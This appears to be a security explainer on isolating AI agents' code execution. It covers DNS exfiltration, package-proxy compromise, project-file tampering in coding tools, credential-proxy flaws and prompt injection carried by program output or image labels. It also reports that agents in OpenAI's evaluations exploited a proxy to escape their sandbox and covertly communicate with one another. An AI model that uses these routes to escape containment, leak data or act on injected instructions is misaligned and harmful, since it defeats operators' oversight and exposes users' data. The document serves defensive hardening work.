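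A sandbox that blocks connections can still communicate with the outside through DNS lookups. In BeyondTrust's first test, the program's web request failed as expected, but the DNS lookup before it had already reached an outside server. This is hard to notice from inside the sandbox because the program gets an error either way. A maintainer testing a sandbox should therefore look up a name in a domain they own and check whether the query reached that domain's DNS server.

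BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. Amazon deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change its documentation instead. Amazon said publicly that the service was operating as expected. Code in Sandbox mode can access S3, Amazon's file storage, and needs name resolution to find it. Amazon advised customers who want complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the code to a private network the customer controls.

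Sandbox mode needs a resolver to reach S3, but that doesn't explain why the resolver should answer queries for any domain on the internet. Amazon closed the route after all on April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

VPC mode also depends on how the customer sets it up. BeyondTrust's instructions include rules for ordinary connections and a DNS firewall, which filters lookups. A customer who leaves out the firewall could have the same leak.

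Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the same leak in AgentCore. Docker Sandboxes had one too, because Docker applied its list of permitted destinations to web traffic but not to lookups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions before 0.33.0 as affected. In another flaw on the stack.watch list, existing sandboxes lost their block on ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, when the Docker service restarted. A sandbox needs to apply one policy to every kind of traffic and reapply it at each start.

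Running the container with `--network none` prevents this leak, but making its filesystem read-only doesn't. An import screen that blocks the same four modules as DrugClaw's would stop the usual ways of making DNS lookups, but AgentCore comes with more than 270 third-party packages, including pandas, which can still trigger a lookup by fetching a table from a URL. The screen would also have to cover shell commands and JavaScript.

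The damage depends on what the code can read. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit let the code read every S3 storage bucket and every secret in the customer's account. A narrower role would have limited what the code could leak through DNS lookups.

### Services that have their own internet connection

Many sandboxes block internet access but allow connections to a package proxy, a server that downloads software packages and keeps copies for the machines behind it. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had exploited a previously unknown flaw in one such proxy, Artifactory, to escape their sandbox and compromise Hugging Face's environment.

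An allowlist determines which services the code can contact, but it doesn't limit what those services can do. A package proxy needs its own internet connection, so anyone who takes over the proxy gets that connection too. The proxy is also a large program that handles requests from untrusted code. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the release notes for a repaired version of Artifactory, one such proxy, list eight vulnerabilities. Operators should treat the proxy as part of the sandbox's boundary and patch it as promptly as the kernel.

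Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends giving agents the narrowest interface that does the job, limiting access by task and destination, and monitoring permitted paths for unusual behaviour. A package proxy could apply this by letting sandboxes download packages but not upload them or change settings, and by connecting only to the registries it copies from. An operator could also fill the proxy's store with approved packages in advance and then disconnect the proxy from the internet. Agents could still attack the proxy, but they would have to find another route from there to the internet.

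Monitoring might have helped in OpenAI's case, because two incidents came before the intrusion at Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI's agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it, which caused an outage.

Of the three protections, only removing network access would clearly have stopped this. A read-only filesystem in the sandbox doesn't protect another machine, and an import screen doesn't inspect what an agent does at the command line. Running without a network is practical if the image already contains the packages, as MuninAI's does. CodeAlchemy uses its proxy only during setup, which shortens the time available for an attack.

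### Files that a trusted program opens later

A coding agent has to write to a project folder, so its sandbox usually allows this and protects everything outside the folder. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) presents seven findings by Pillar Security in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of the findings, the agent changed project files, and a program outside the sandbox later ran those files or followed their settings.

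| Tool | What the agent changed | What acted on it outside | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python interpreter in the project's own environment | An extension that looks for interpreters | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data in a folder with an unusual name | The Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Settings for hooks | The part of Cursor that runs hooks | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
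| Antigravity | Settings for project tasks | The editor's task runner | Accepted as valid, then downgraded |

The other three findings had different causes. One relied on Docker's control socket, and another on a macOS sandbox profile that allowed everything it did not explicitly block. In the third, Codex approved a command by its name without checking its arguments. OpenAI paid a bounty for that report and fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0.

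Google, which makes Antigravity, downgraded both findings in it because it considered them difficult to exploit. For the macOS profile, it explained that an attacker would have to deceive the user or rely on them trusting a project with hidden instructions. That requirement does limit attacks, but developers often open other people's projects, and Google still classed both reports as valid vulnerabilities. Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either. Pillar has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product that monitors this kind of handover, but fixes by Cursor and OpenAI support its findings.

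Many files in a project folder determine what other programs run, but the sandboxes' designers had assumed that the folder contains only data. NVIDIA's rule against writing to configuration files would have covered the hooks and tasks, but it might have missed the interpreter, which is a program. Cursor already had rules for protected paths, but the unusual folder name bypassed them. A list of protected files, like a blocklist of modules, can therefore miss something dangerous.

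Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. Another fix is to give the agent its own copy of the project. Docker Sandboxes offers this as an option, but by default the agent works on the developer's live folder. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese account of Docker's advice, warns that the default leaves Git hooks and build files within the agent's reach. A changed hook doesn't appear in `git diff`, the command developers use to review changes.

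A separate copy of the project is safe only if the developer brings the work back carefully. stack.watch describes a flaw in which Git, running on the host, could start a program named in the project's settings while fetching work from a sandbox's copy. That sandbox had only read access to the original project, so it couldn't change those settings, but a second sandbox with write access could have changed them earlier. Docker fixed this in version 0.50.0.

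A read-only project folder would have prevented all four findings in the table, but the agent couldn't have edited the project. A read-only setting can also fail. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a host folder that an operator had attached to Docker Sandboxes as read-only remained writable through a second path. Cutting off the container's network access doesn't help, because the program that runs the file is on the host and has the host's connection. An import screen wouldn't help much either, since coding agents often change files with an editing tool instead of a Python program.

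An agent that only analyses data can avoid most of this by returning plain values. If it has to return files, the supervisor should accept only the expected names, formats and sizes. A chart saved as an image carries less risk than one saved as a web page, which can contain scripts that run in the reader's browser. Links in the output folder are also a risk. Docker's copy command once followed links that a sandbox had placed there, so when a user ran it, it could read or overwrite host files outside the shared folder.

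### Keys that stay outside the sandbox

Agents need keys to use services such as GitHub or a model provider. A key inside the sandbox is only as safe as the sandbox's file and process permissions. *Security Advisory* (Daytona, April 2026) describes a process in Daytona's sandboxes that held the user's key in memory. The default image let anyone become root through `sudo` without a password, so any code that could run commands could read the key. Daytona fixed the problem on the day it received the report. The `no-new-privileges` option would have blocked this use of `sudo`.

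Docker Sandboxes keeps the real key on the host. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works:

1. The sandbox holds a placeholder instead of the key.
2. When a program sends a web request, a proxy on the host checks whether the request matches a service that the agent may use.
3. If it does, the proxy adds the real key and forwards the request.

Code in the sandbox can't read the key, so the design depends on the proxy sending it to the right place. CVE-2026-136998 was a flaw in that step involving kits, which are packages of settings for running a particular agent in a sandbox. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), Docker recorded the permitted domains when a developer approved a kit, but on later runs it checked only that the developer had approved the service, not the destination. A malicious update to an approved kit could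 therefore direct the key to an attacker's server without the developer seeing a new approval request.

The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker introduced it in version 0.43.0 and fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on November 30, 2026. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the new version checks each destination against those approved for that type of credential. If a credential has no approved destination, Docker treats it as missing, so the proxy now fails closed.

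Docker had already made a similar change for keys that users define themselves. According to its release notes for version 0.51.0, dated November 3, the proxy no longer inserts such a key unless the user has named a destination (Docker, 2026). The built-in services got the equivalent protection four weeks later.

PCQuest reports that the researcher, Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs, demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. The sandbox's logs are of limited use for finding past thefts because they recorded that Docker had allowed a connection, but not that it had added a key. Developers who used third-party kits with an affected version should replace their keys and check their providers' usage and billing records.

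An import screen would have missed this flaw because the change was in a kit's settings, and a read-only filesystem doesn't affect where a proxy sends a key. Without network access, the proxy would have had no requests to add keys to, but an agent running inside the sandbox couldn't have called its model. The agent can instead run outside the container and send in only the programs it generates, so the container doesn't need a key.

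Limiting what a key can do helps even after it leaks. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images with decoy keys. In the first round, bots used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes, so replacing a key after noticing a leak would usually have been too late. In the second round, some OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to consume tokens. However, the bots were looking for any key they could exploit, and an attacker interested in one company might still use a restricted key for whatever it allows.

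Docker Sandboxes can let code in a sandbox sign in to other machines with the developer's SSH key without letting it copy the key. An attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection can use that access for as long as the sandbox runs. A developer can limit the harm by allowing connections only to the machines the task needs and by using a key that has few permissions on them.

### Text that goes back to the model

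Even the strictest container returns text to the model, and that text can include an attacker's instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent for the most common complaints in a table of customer messages, and one customer has repeatedly submitted a message telling AI systems to send the table to an outside address. A correct program counts the messages and prints the most frequent ones, including that one. The attacker's instruction is then in the model's prompt, even though the sandbox worked as intended.

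When Python can't convert a piece of text to a number, the error message often quotes the text. A system that returns errors to the model for repair may therefore pass along part of a hostile file, even if the program was never meant to print any of that file.

Docker's assistant Ask Gordon had a related flaw. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution* (2026), the security company Noma found that the assistant followed instructions hidden in the descriptive labels of a container image. It passed them to a gateway that runs tools for language models, and the gateway ran the tools with the user's Docker privileges and without further checks. Docker fixed the flaw in version 4.50.0, released in November 2025. Trusting a program's output would rest on the same assumption as trusting an image's labels, that text retrieved as information can't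 act as a command.

Text that a program prints can carry instructions to the model, and neither import screening nor a locked-down container prevents this. The import screen checks the program's code, not its output, and the text can reach the model without a network connection or writable file. A supervisor can instead restrict the format of the result. If the question is how many customers complained, it can accept a single whole number and reject everything else, so the result can't contain an instruction. It can also replace the text of an error with the error's type and line number, though this makes some repairs harder.

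These restrictions don't work when the user wants to read the messages themselves, so the operator has to limit what the model can do after reading them. *17,600 Actions* advises against letting retrieved content change an agent's policy or grant it new capabilities. If the model's only tool is the container with no network, a hidden instruction can spoil the answer or waste computing time, but it can't send the table anywhere. If the model can also send email, the same instruction could make it email the table to someone without running any code in the sandbox. An operator could withhold the email tool while the model handles untrusted text, then start a new conversation before restoring the tool.

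### How much access to grant

Amazon's three modes reflect a choice that every operator has to make. Amazon recommends the public mode, which has no network restrictions, for development and testing. It recommends sandbox mode for production work with data in S3, and VPC mode for customers who need complete isolation or access to private databases. The strictest mode also takes the most work to set up. More generally, each extra kind of access adds channels to those already open:

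| Access | Work it allows | Channels it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only data and a printed result | Calculations on supplied data | Text returned to the model |
| A writable copy of a project | Coding with packages already in the image | Files that people or programs later open |
| A proxy to a few services | Installing packages and calling a model provider | Name lookups, the services themselves and credentials |
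| An open network | Development that needs unpredictable downloads | Any destination on the internet |

Strict isolation is a good choice for the first kind of work because it has almost no drawbacks there. It is much harder to justify for a coding agent that has to find and install software, because even the looser policy that Davidovich and colleagues tested lowered success rates.

Code can leak data only if it has both the data and a way to send it out. If an agent doesn't need both at once, the system can install packages first, close the network as CodeAlchemy does, and only then supply private data. When the agent has to look things up online after reading private files, the operator can instead limit what could leak by supplying only the columns or files the task needs.

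Exceptions also tend to stay in place after they are needed. In Docker Sandboxes before version 0.53.0, a network port that an operator had closed could open again when the sandbox restarted. Long lists of permitted destinations are hard to review, and Docker warns that a policy that blocks everything except a long list is closer to an open policy than it looks. It recommends recording what agents may access in a document the team can review, instead of keeping the list on each developer's laptop.
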